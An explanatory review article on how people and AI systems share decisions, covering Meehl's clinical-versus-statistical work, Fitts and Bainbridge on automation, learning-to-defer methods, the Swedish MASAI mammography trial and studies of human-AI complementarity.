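# Human judgement in automated decision-making: how people and AI systems share decisions

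## Why people are kept in automated decisions

Banks, courts, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use software to make or help make decisions about individual people. A decision about a case is automated if software makes or largely determines it. Many of these organisations also keep a person in the process to check results, deal with odd cases or answer for mistakes. Around 1950, psychologists and engineers began studying how people and machines should share this kind of work, and lawyers and philosophers have since joined them.

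A bank might use a statistical model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default from their application form, and lend if the estimate falls below a cut-off. People can be involved in these decisions in at least four ways. A credit committee can set the rules beforehand, choosing which facts the model may use and where the cut-off lies. A loan officer can read every application alongside the model's estimate and approve each result. A supervisor can let the decisions go out unread, watch the totals and intervene if, say, refusals in one town suddenly double. A reviewer can hear appeals from people the bank has refused.

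Telling an applicant that "a human is involved" tells her very little, because these people see different things. The committee shapes every decision but never meets an applicant. The officer sees each file, though perhaps only for a minute or two. The supervisor can spot patterns across files but will probably miss a single bad refusal. The reviewer has the most time per case but sees a lopsided sample, since nobody appeals when they are wrongly given a loan, and many people with a good case never appeal.

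A workflow in which a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision is called a hybrid arrangement, or a human-AI collaboration space. *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, by Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, defines hybrid decision-making more narrowly, as an attempt to blend human and machine processes in pursuit of a shared goal. In cooperation, by contrast, the two sides benefit each other but keep distinct goals. An officer who countersigns a system's estimate barely meets the paper's definition of hybrid decision-making. Human oversight means monitoring an automated system with the power to correct or stop it. The supervisor does this all day and the officer does it one file at a time, but a committee that sets a cut-off and has no further involvement does not exercise oversight.

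### Meehl and the broken leg

The oldest evidence on whether a loan officer adds anything to an automated decision comes from clinical psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways to make a forecast from the facts about a patient, using either a clinician's judgement or a formula. He reviewed the studies then available and concluded that they strongly favoured the formula. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, also credits him with persuading psychologists that the comparison was a real problem worth studying.

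Meehl's conclusion held up. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cited a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields. The clinician did better than the formula in no more than 5 per cent of them. The remaining studies include ties as well as wins for the formula.

A person should still overrule the formula when she knows a decisive fact that it does not take into account. Meehl gave the example of a formula that assigns a high probability to a certain professor going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, and she needs no special gift for weighing evidence to see this. Researchers call this a broken-leg case. A loan officer meets one when she knows that the applicant's employer announced its closure yesterday, or that the missed payment on the file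 was the bank's own mistake.

An officer who can overrule the model when she knows a decisive fact it lacks can also overrule it on a hunch. Her reversals improve accuracy only if she is good at spotting the model's errors. Suppose the model gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts right, all errors are equally bad, and the officer reverses 100 of the model's answers. If she picks them at random, about 20 reversals correct an error and 80 create one, so the number of correct forecasts falls from 800 to 740. To break even, 50 of her 100 reversals must correct errors, which means she has to find errors at two and a half times the rate at which they occur. This gets harder as the model improves. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to find errors at ten times the rate at which they occur.

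### Who does what

Engineers approached the problem by asking which tasks to hand over to machines. In 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University drew up a research plan for American air traffic control. They considered four futures for the human operator in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The operator might have no role in a fully automatic system, monitor such a system, perform certain critical functions while machines did most of the work, or stay in charge with the help of better displays and computers.

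*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list, which compared people with machines to help decide which tasks to give each. People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

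Taken literally, the 1951 Fitts list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors were rightly more cautious, since nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Credit models, for example, now reason inductively from past borrowers to the next one, and the list assigned inductive reasoning to people. Critics also raised the deeper objection that anyone who can describe a task exactly can in principle build a machine for it, so the human column ends up holding the tasks that nobody has managed to describe. By 1962 Fitts himself thought the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough account of what designers automate, though many designers have used it more ambitiously.

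In 1951, Fitts and colleagues also concluded that people make poor monitors, a less famous finding that bears more directly on oversight. During long stretches of inactivity, people get bored, lose attention and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot decide intelligently in an emergency. The group recommended that machines monitor people instead. For instance, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The bank's equivalent would be software that checks the officer's approvals against the lending rules.

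*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles and treated automation as a matter of degree, with ten levels. The scale became standard in roughly the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the person. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

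The loan officer who approves each result works at level 5, and the supervisor at around level 7 or 8. The scale covers only the moment of decision, so it leaves out the credit committee and the appeals reviewer. It also describes only formal authority, so a bank can put its officer at level 5 on paper even if she approves every result without reading it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of how such authority becomes empty, drawing on industrial process plants and flight decks. She started with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as he can. He leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Losing the easy parts of the job makes the hard parts harder.

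Typically the operator must now watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. After enough time spent only watching, the experienced operator performs like a novice again. But operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, and the task then demands more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

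People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo the calculation in time, so he can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the judgement that the company thought inadequate.

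Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, mostly of systems that keep running while the operator thinks. A loan officer can take her time over a file, and Bainbridge herself thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The takeover problem is therefore milder for a loan officer, but the checking problem is just as bad, because she too must judge an estimate that the bank trusts more than it trusts her. De Winter and Dodou point out that, before Bainbridge, the 1951 group had warned that pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose some of their manual control skill.

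### Five reasons, and how they collide

A bank that keeps its officer after all this could have several reasons, and they ask different things of her.

It is doubtful that keeping people in automated decisions generally improves accuracy, though that is the obvious reason to do it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks.

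Exceptional cases give a narrower reason to keep people involved. An officer who is worse than the model on ordinary files can still be worth keeping if she catches the exceptions, or "broken legs", and leaves the ordinary files alone. The same reasoning applies to situations that nobody planned for. Fitts and colleagues mentioned automatic telephone exchanges that broke down completely under the load of a disaster, when informed observers believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. They doubted that the example generalised. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge's argument and makes a stronger claim, that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability even though few of their usual remedies, such as procedures and training, would work without it.

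Another reason to keep people involved is justice to the individual. Aristotle thought that no general statement could be correct about some matters, including human behaviour. German lawyers call the corresponding ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case, which means assessing each person on her own circumstances without inferring anything from how similar people behaved. A statistical model cannot do this because it gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same entries on the form, and a longer form only makes the groups smaller. A loan officer can listen to a reason that the form does not cover. For example, an applicant may have a bad record because a violent partner ran up debts in her name. Even if the model's forecast is sound, many people would think it wrong to hold the record against her. This differs from a broken-leg case, where the extra fact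 matters because it improves the forecast. Officers also generalise from the borrowers they remember, so their decisions can fall short of this ideal too.

Accountability requires somebody who can give reasons and take the consequences. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes a wider anxiety about power passing from people to machines, and a legal response that gives people the right to have a human decide. European data protection law already included the idea and American law was moving the same way, especially in criminal justice, although no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. If an officer cannot realistically change the outcome, her signature only gives the applicant somebody to blame.

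The last reason is to preserve people's skill. If officers stop assessing loans, the bank may have nobody able to do it when the model fails. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If loan officers practised in the same way, future applicants would benefit, but the applicants they assessed for practice might get worse decisions than the model would have made.

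An arrangement that serves one of these reasons can work against another. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) examine complementarity, which means that a person working with AI makes fewer errors than either would alone. They point out that such a team can still widen the gap in error rates between groups or undermine accountability. Complementarity is also a purely relative test, so a poor judge using a poor model can pass it by making slightly fewer errors than either would alone, and still perform poorly.

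The choice is harder when the model makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person. Suppose the model alone gets 80 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and the officer working with it gets 100 wrong. If only accuracy mattered, the bank should remove her from the process. But she may also hear out every applicant she refuses, explain the refusal and answer for it later. Somebody then has to decide whether that is worth 20 extra mistakes, each of which harms an applicant or the bank, and more data on error rates can't settle the question.

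A bank can avoid some of the conflict between these reasons by giving people a different role for each. It can leave routine approvals to the model, give a reviewer enough time to hear appeals properly, and make named committee members accountable for the cut-off. This plan does little to preserve skill, because a reviewer who sees only contested refusals gets no practice on ordinary applications.

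### The case for rules

All of this assumes that discretion is good for the applicant as long as it does not reduce accuracy too much, which many people dispute. Two officers can read the same file and reach different answers, and an applicant whose loan depends on which officer reads her file has a complaint even if neither is prejudiced. Bureaucracies adopted formal rules partly to avoid this arbitrariness. People can also debate a published rule before anyone applies it, and if it turns out to be wrong, the bank can correct it for everybody at once, which is faster than correcting the habits of two hundred officers.

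American judges disagreed over whether rules should limit their discretion in criminal sentencing. michaelgheller, in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, quotes an account of the dispute by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Judge Marvin Frankel had argued for impersonal sentencing rules, and a new law introduced sentencing guidelines to curb the "unfettered discretion" of judges and parole authorities. Many judges objected that the guidelines stopped them from taking proper account of the particulars of a case. Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal judge, argued that judges can be fair only by looking into the complications of each case, and that guidelines prevent them from doing so.

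Frankel's side has the stronger argument where officers or judges differ for no reason they could defend. But treating like cases alike requires somebody to decide which cases are alike, and a rule can compare only the facts it includes. Exam scores don't show that one student sat the exam in a second language, and payment records don't show that one borrower had a violent partner. A rule that leaves out such facts treats different people the same way every time, across large numbers of cases. People have to decide which facts to include, and in the bank the credit committee does this. For routine lending, the committee should probably exercise most of the judgement, as long as a refused applicant can still reach somebody with the power to act on a fact the committee didn't think to ask about.

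## Choosing which cases go to a person

A bank that leaves routine loans to its model and sends the rest to an officer has to identify the routine ones before anybody has read them. In practice, software does this too. When the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, researchers call this deferral. Large online platforms moderate content in roughly this way. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. Either the system or a person decides each case, so the problem differs from combining two judgements on the same case. It is more like choosing which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval.

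### A fixed threshold

The simplest system first scores the case, for instance by estimating that an applicant has a 12 per cent chance of default. It then calculates the chance that its prediction is correct, which is 88 per cent if it predicts that she will repay. If that chance is above a set threshold, the system decides the case. Otherwise, it defers to a person. With a threshold of 85 per cent, and with both kinds of error equally bad, the bank's system would approve applicants whose risk of default is below 15 per cent, refuse those above 85 per cent, and send everyone in between to the officer.

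The engineer C. K. Chow studied this problem from 1957 onwards, starting with machines that read characters. The approach that grew out of his work assigns a fixed penalty to every deferral. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and *c* for a deferral. If a system has a chance *p* of being right, its expected penalty for deciding is 1 − *p*. It should therefore defer when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c*. If the penalty for deferring is 0.15, the threshold is 0.85.

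All this depends on the confidence figures being calibrated, meaning that the system is right on about 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. Calibration can be very poor. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The score was informative on mathematics problems, but on medical questions accuracy barely changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed. Even then, the larger of two Qwen models was right only 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent. A hospital that treated unanimous answers as certain would never defer those questions to a person, and would get between a fifth and a third of them wrong. Much larger models may well be better calibrated, but a hospital would have to check this on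 its own cases.

### Learning to defer

A fixed penalty for passing a case to a person also assumes that the person is equally useful on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. A confidence threshold would send those patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should decide despite its low confidence. They called their alternative learning to defer, and proved that it reduces to the fixed-penalty approach when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. A threshold of 0.85 therefore suits an expert who has an 85 per cent chance of being right on any case, if consulting them adds no penalty.

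Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the goal as a single loss for the whole system. Let *x* be the facts on the file, *y* the right answer, *h(x)* the model's answer and *m* the expert's answer. Let *r(x)* be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides. The loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. In words, the loss counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases she receives. Mistakes that either would have made on the other's cases don't matter.

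The rule that minimises this loss is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on a case with these facts. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the best chance any model could have of being right from the same facts. So the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on this case. If her time has a price, her advantage must be at least that large.

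An invented example with three cases shows how the rule and a threshold can send different cases to a person. The last row gives the average accuracy of each arrangement.

| Case | Model alone | Expert alone | Optimal rule | Threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.90 | model decides | model decides |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | model decides | expert decides |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | expert decides | expert decides |
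| Average accuracy | 0.79 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.857 |

The threshold sends case B to the expert because the model's confidence in it is low, even though the expert does worse on it. Both arrangements still perform better than either the model or the expert alone.

In this example the bank could fix the problem by lowering the threshold to 0.70, but changing the threshold doesn't always work. Suppose the expert were right 90 per cent of the time on case B and 55 per cent on case C. The rule would then defer only B, but any threshold high enough to defer B, where the model's confidence is 0.80, would also defer C, where it is 0.60. A threshold sorts cases only by the model's confidence, which here is lowest on the case the expert is most likely to get wrong.

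Standard training methods cannot minimise the loss directly, because each error counts as either 0 or 1, which leaves no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag instead use a substitute loss that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, training raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that case right. The system then picks whichever answer scores highest. They proved that minimising the substitute loss leads to the optimal rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

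A more obvious method is to train the most accurate model possible, train a second one to predict when the expert is right, and give each case to the first model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this can go wrong when the model is simple. If the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, a simple model trained to fit both can end up fitting neither. It would do better to learn only the smaller group and defer the larger one to the expert. The model that works best with an expert can therefore be less accurate alone, which is a problem when the expert is unavailable. Madras and colleagues mention a training adjustment that keeps the model accurate on its own.

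### What the file leaves out

The optimal rule uses only the facts on the file, so it is less useful for the exceptions that were a main reason to keep the loan officer. If an applicant's employer announced its closure yesterday, her file still looks like thousands of others on which the model was right. The system therefore decides the case itself, and an officer who knows about the closure has no chance to use that knowledge. The system can learn from past decisions that officers tend to know more about some groups, such as seasonal workers, but not which of those workers has a decisive fact missing from the file.

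*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension in which the system chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, each with a fee. An officer who is the weaker judge unaided can become the best choice if an employment check prevents enough of her usual mistakes to justify its fee. But the system has to choose the source before seeing its contents, so it will order checks where they usually help, and an applicant with an unusual problem in an ordinary-looking file will still get no check. An appeal that the applicant can start herself would probably help her more than a better method of assigning experts and checks.

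Routing also changes who gets a decision from a person. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly artificial data with three simulated decision-makers: one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent across groups. Models that could defer to these decision-makers improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, or both. If officers treat a group badly, the method sends them fewer of that group's files. Those applicants may get fairer decisions, but they lose the hearing from a person that other applicants still get. A bank that promises everyone a human decision can't route cases this way.

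### The Swedish mammography trial

Most research on deferral uses benchmark datasets, but MASAI, the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, tested a form of routing on patients. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two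 read those with a score of 10. This is simpler than learning to defer, because the score estimates only the risk of cancer, not how well the radiologists would read a given image.

The first analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and the false positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both.

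Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't enough to show that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

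The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, defined as producing at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. It met that standard narrowly. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. ecancer's report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12 per cent reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

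The gain in sensitivity is firmer but harder to interpret. ecancer reports that screening caught 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The difference in interval cancers was much smaller, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Some of the extra cancers found by screening would presumably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and screening is meant to catch those early, but others might never have surfaced. In the first analysis, 60 of the cancers found in the AI group were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. The final analysis is somewhat reassuring because the higher sensitivity held for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the extra cancers would have surfaced.

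MASAI has two large gaps as evidence about routing. First, a radiologist still read every image, so the trial tested removing the second reader and never let the AI clear a woman alone. Second, the AI did more than route examinations. It also marked suspicious areas on images with risk scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologist saw these marks after a first look without them. Radiologists also saw every risk score, and were told to recall women with scores in the top 1 per cent for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The better detection may come from the marks, the scores, the instructions or the routing, and the trial can't separate them. Separating them would take further groups of women, such as one with routing but no marks and one with marks but two readers for everybody. The radiologists were also mostly experienced, and less experienced ones might do worse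 when reading alone. The trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

A Norwegian study, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, gives some idea of what full deferral might do. It used 99,489 past examinations to calculate what would have happened if radiologists had not read those with low AI scores. Leaving out scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 55.4 per cent of the examinations from their workload and missed 15 of the 688 cancers found at screening. Leaving out scores of 1 to 7 would have removed 70.8 per cent and missed 21. The lower cutoff saves about 3,700 examinations for each cancer missed, but raising it from 5 to 7 saves only about 2,500 for each additional cancer missed. Somebody has to choose the cutoff by weighing radiologists' work against missed cancers, which amounts to setting Chow's price of a deferral. The calculation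 assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as well as before, although a much larger share would contain cancer.

### When the expert gets tired

The optimal rule compares the model with an expert whose accuracy stays the same all day, but real experts' accuracy varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine people in a well-known image-labelling dataset passed its attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

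Their remedy is to let the expert's chance of being right vary over time in the rule, so that the system defers when her current chance is at least as high as the model's. They built two versions. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case, including whether the expert was right on the last deferred case whose outcome is known.

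Mou and colleagues first tested the network on simple photographs, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real labellers. The whole system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary learning to defer. They then replayed the 200 answers that each labeller had actually given, and the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With so few answers, the 0.8-point gain can't be distinguished from zero. Their chest X-ray test also showed a clear gain, but they based its invented expert on a fatigue study and deliberately exaggerated the drift to tell the methods apart.

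Most of the gain came from the learned timetable. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points when she tired in the usual pattern. A hospital might get much of the benefit by sending fewer borderline images late in the morning. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from her pattern, which is also when a router is most likely to make mistakes. If it stops sending her cases because she has been making errors, it receives no new evidence about her and can't detect when she has recovered.

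A router can also cause the fatigue it then has to adapt to. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls with every case she handles. Cases that the AI decides don't tire her. Deferring to her whenever she is the better judge is no longer optimal, because handling a case on which she is only slightly better may make her less accurate on a later case where she is needed much more. Their system plans over the whole session and keeps her share of the cases within set limits. It was generally more accurate than the rival methods across four image datasets.

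That result is weak evidence of how much a real workplace would gain, since Zhang and colleagues simulated all the experts. On one dataset, the simulated expert's accuracy peaks at between 80 and 100 per cent, then falls towards 40 or 50 per cent within a session of 200 images. A decline that fast makes any method that accounts for fatigue look good. The simulated errors also don't depend on how hard the image is, and accuracy never recovers before the session ends.

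Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use hour-by-hour records of an expert's accuracy to monitor individual workers. They also point out that whenever the system rates the expert as less reliable, the model handles more cases with less human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is the one making mistakes. They recommend that experts remain able to override the model.

### Queues and limited time

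The optimal deferral rule can send staff more cases than they can handle. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most work in the field studies one model and one person, with a deferral rule learned beforehand from past decisions. The paper's method gives each decision-maker a long-run limit on workload and learns their strengths as cases come in.

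Saketos and colleagues found that a system should lower its threshold for deferring cases as the review queue grows. Each deferred case makes later ones wait, so the penalty for deferring rises with the number already waiting. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. One new case arrived each round, and an expert had a 35 per cent chance of clearing one. If experts cleared every case before the next arrived, the system should defer whenever its chance of being right was below 0.75. With the slower experts in the experiments, the researchers' formula puts the threshold at no more than about 0.69 even when no cases are waiting. It falls further as the queue grows, and with eight cases waiting the system can't defer at all.

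Changing the threshold for human review according to how busy reviewers are makes sense as a way to manage a queue, but it's hard to defend to an applicant. Two people with identical files can get different treatment because one applied on a quiet day and the other on a busy one. The bank could hire more reviewers for busy periods or let some applicants wait longer, but either would cost money that changing the threshold saves.

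The queue also limits what the system can learn, because it gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the case and an expert reviews it. If the model has a few lucky successes at some confidence level, a system that relies on the running average of its accuracy will stop deferring cases at that level and get no more feedback to correct the average. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises only as reviewed cases accumulate. On the medical questions, a system that treated the model's confidence as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. However, the experiments used a simulated queue with experts who were always right. Real reviewers facing a backlog probably make more mistakes, which would be a reason to defer even less than the formula recommends.

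### Thin records and hard cases

To apply the optimal rule, a bank needs to know how often each officer is right on each kind of case, but its records usually cover too few cases to show this. If an officer has been right on 85 per cent of 200 checked files, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. For a type of file she has seen only 20 times, it is about 16 points. In the invented example, the model and the expert were 5 points apart on case B, and a bank with records like these could not tell which was better. When an officer refuses a loan, the bank also never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

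Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling gives the bank enough files, but the system then chooses cases to suit an average officer, who may differ from the one on duty. The bank has little alternative when an officer is new.

A router that works well also leaves people with only the hard cases. Bainbridge's point that losing the easy parts of a job makes the rest harder applies here. The simulations mostly leave this effect out, because their experts' accuracy depends on time or workload, not on the difficulty of the case. An officer's past record may come from a normal mix of files, where the easy ones gave her a rest and reminded her what an ordinary applicant looks like. She may not do as well when every file is borderline.

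Her results will also look worse than they are. In the invented example, the optimal rule gives the expert case C, on which she is right 85 per cent of the time and the model would be right only 60 per cent of the time. The model keeps cases A and B, on which it is right 88.5 per cent of the time. A manager who compares the expert's 85 per cent with the model's 88.5 per cent will conclude that she is weaker than the model and send her fewer cases.

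The bank can get a fairer comparison by mixing some randomly chosen routine files into the officer's pile without telling her which they are. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra deferrals for a related reason, to notice when an expert has recovered. If the bank keeps the model's decision on the routine files, no applicant is worse off, and the bank pays only for the officer's time. It should also look at the files on which she and the model disagreed, because some may contain a fact the model could not take into account.

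## When combining human and AI judgement improves accuracy

A router sends each case to either the model or the officer. Many workplaces instead use both for the same case. The officer forms a view, sees the model's answer, and then decides after considering both.

Whether combining human and AI judgement improves accuracy depends on what the result is compared with. Augmentation means that the person with AI is more accurate than the person alone. This is easy to achieve when the model is more accurate than the person, because she can improve just by copying every answer. Complementarity is harder to achieve, since the person with AI must also be more accurate than the AI alone. Augmentation is the right test where the law requires a person to decide, because the bank can't use the model alone. Where the bank can use the model alone, augmentation doesn't show that the officer adds any accuracy.

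### Eight patterns

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what complementarity requires. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right, in that order, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 010 means that the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the person rejected its advice and stayed wrong.

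There are eight such patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in two of the seven reanalysed medical studies. In both studies, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

| Pattern | Person at first | AI | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
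| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

The final answer is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI is right in the four with a 1 in the middle. Patterns 011 and 111 belong to both groups, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The same method works for the comparison with the person's first answers:

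final answers right − AI answers right = (101 + 001) − (010 + 110)

final answers right − first answers right = (011 + 001) − (100 + 110)

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive. In patterns 001 and 110, the person and the AI gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question and the person then changed her mind anyway. If that never happens, the requirement becomes

101 > 010 and 011 > 100

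In words, the person must be right more often than wrong both when she overrides the AI and when she gives up her own answer for the AI's. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, only the first condition needs checking, because the second follows from it. Cases 010 and 011 together then outnumber 100 and 101 together, so if 101 is larger than 010, 011 must be larger than 100. The break-even point for overrides is the same as for the loan officer in the earlier example, who had to be right in at least half of her 100 reversals.

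On the knee scans, the radiologists were right 76 per cent of the time at first, the AI 80 per cent, and the radiologists with AI 77 per cent. The radiologists switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correctly in 46 cases. They overrode the AI 440 times, and were right in 202 cases and wrong in 238. They also changed 12 answers with which the AI had agreed, 11 of them for the worse. In total they had 46 fewer right answers than the AI, and most of the shortfall came from the overrides. They would have beaten the AI if they had accepted its advice in 47 of the 238 cases where they wrongly overrode it.

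The endoscopists did achieve complementarity. They were right 77 per cent of the time at first, the AI 73 per cent, and the endoscopists with AI 80 per cent. They gained more from good advice than they lost to bad advice, even though they followed bad advice more often than the radiologists did. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the radiologists. But when they started out wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the radiologists.

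### Too few corrections or too many

The AI was less accurate than the clinicians in the three of seven studies that showed complementarity, and more accurate in the four that did not. Campagner and colleagues' own counts are evidence against their description of the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which people come to depend on a strong AI and stop correcting its errors.

| Study without complementarity | Right advice rejected (010) | Wrong advice accepted (100) |
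|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 238 | 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 102 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 649 | 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 350 | 61 |

Across the four studies, clinicians ended up wrong 1,339 times after rejecting correct advice and 169 times after accepting wrong advice, a ratio of about eight to one. They resisted the AI's errors quite reliably, keeping their own answer in 85 to 91 per cent of cases where they had been right and the AI wrong, but they also very often rejected its advice when it was right. This pattern shows under-reliance on the AI, and is the opposite of what would be expected if clinicians deferred to it too much.

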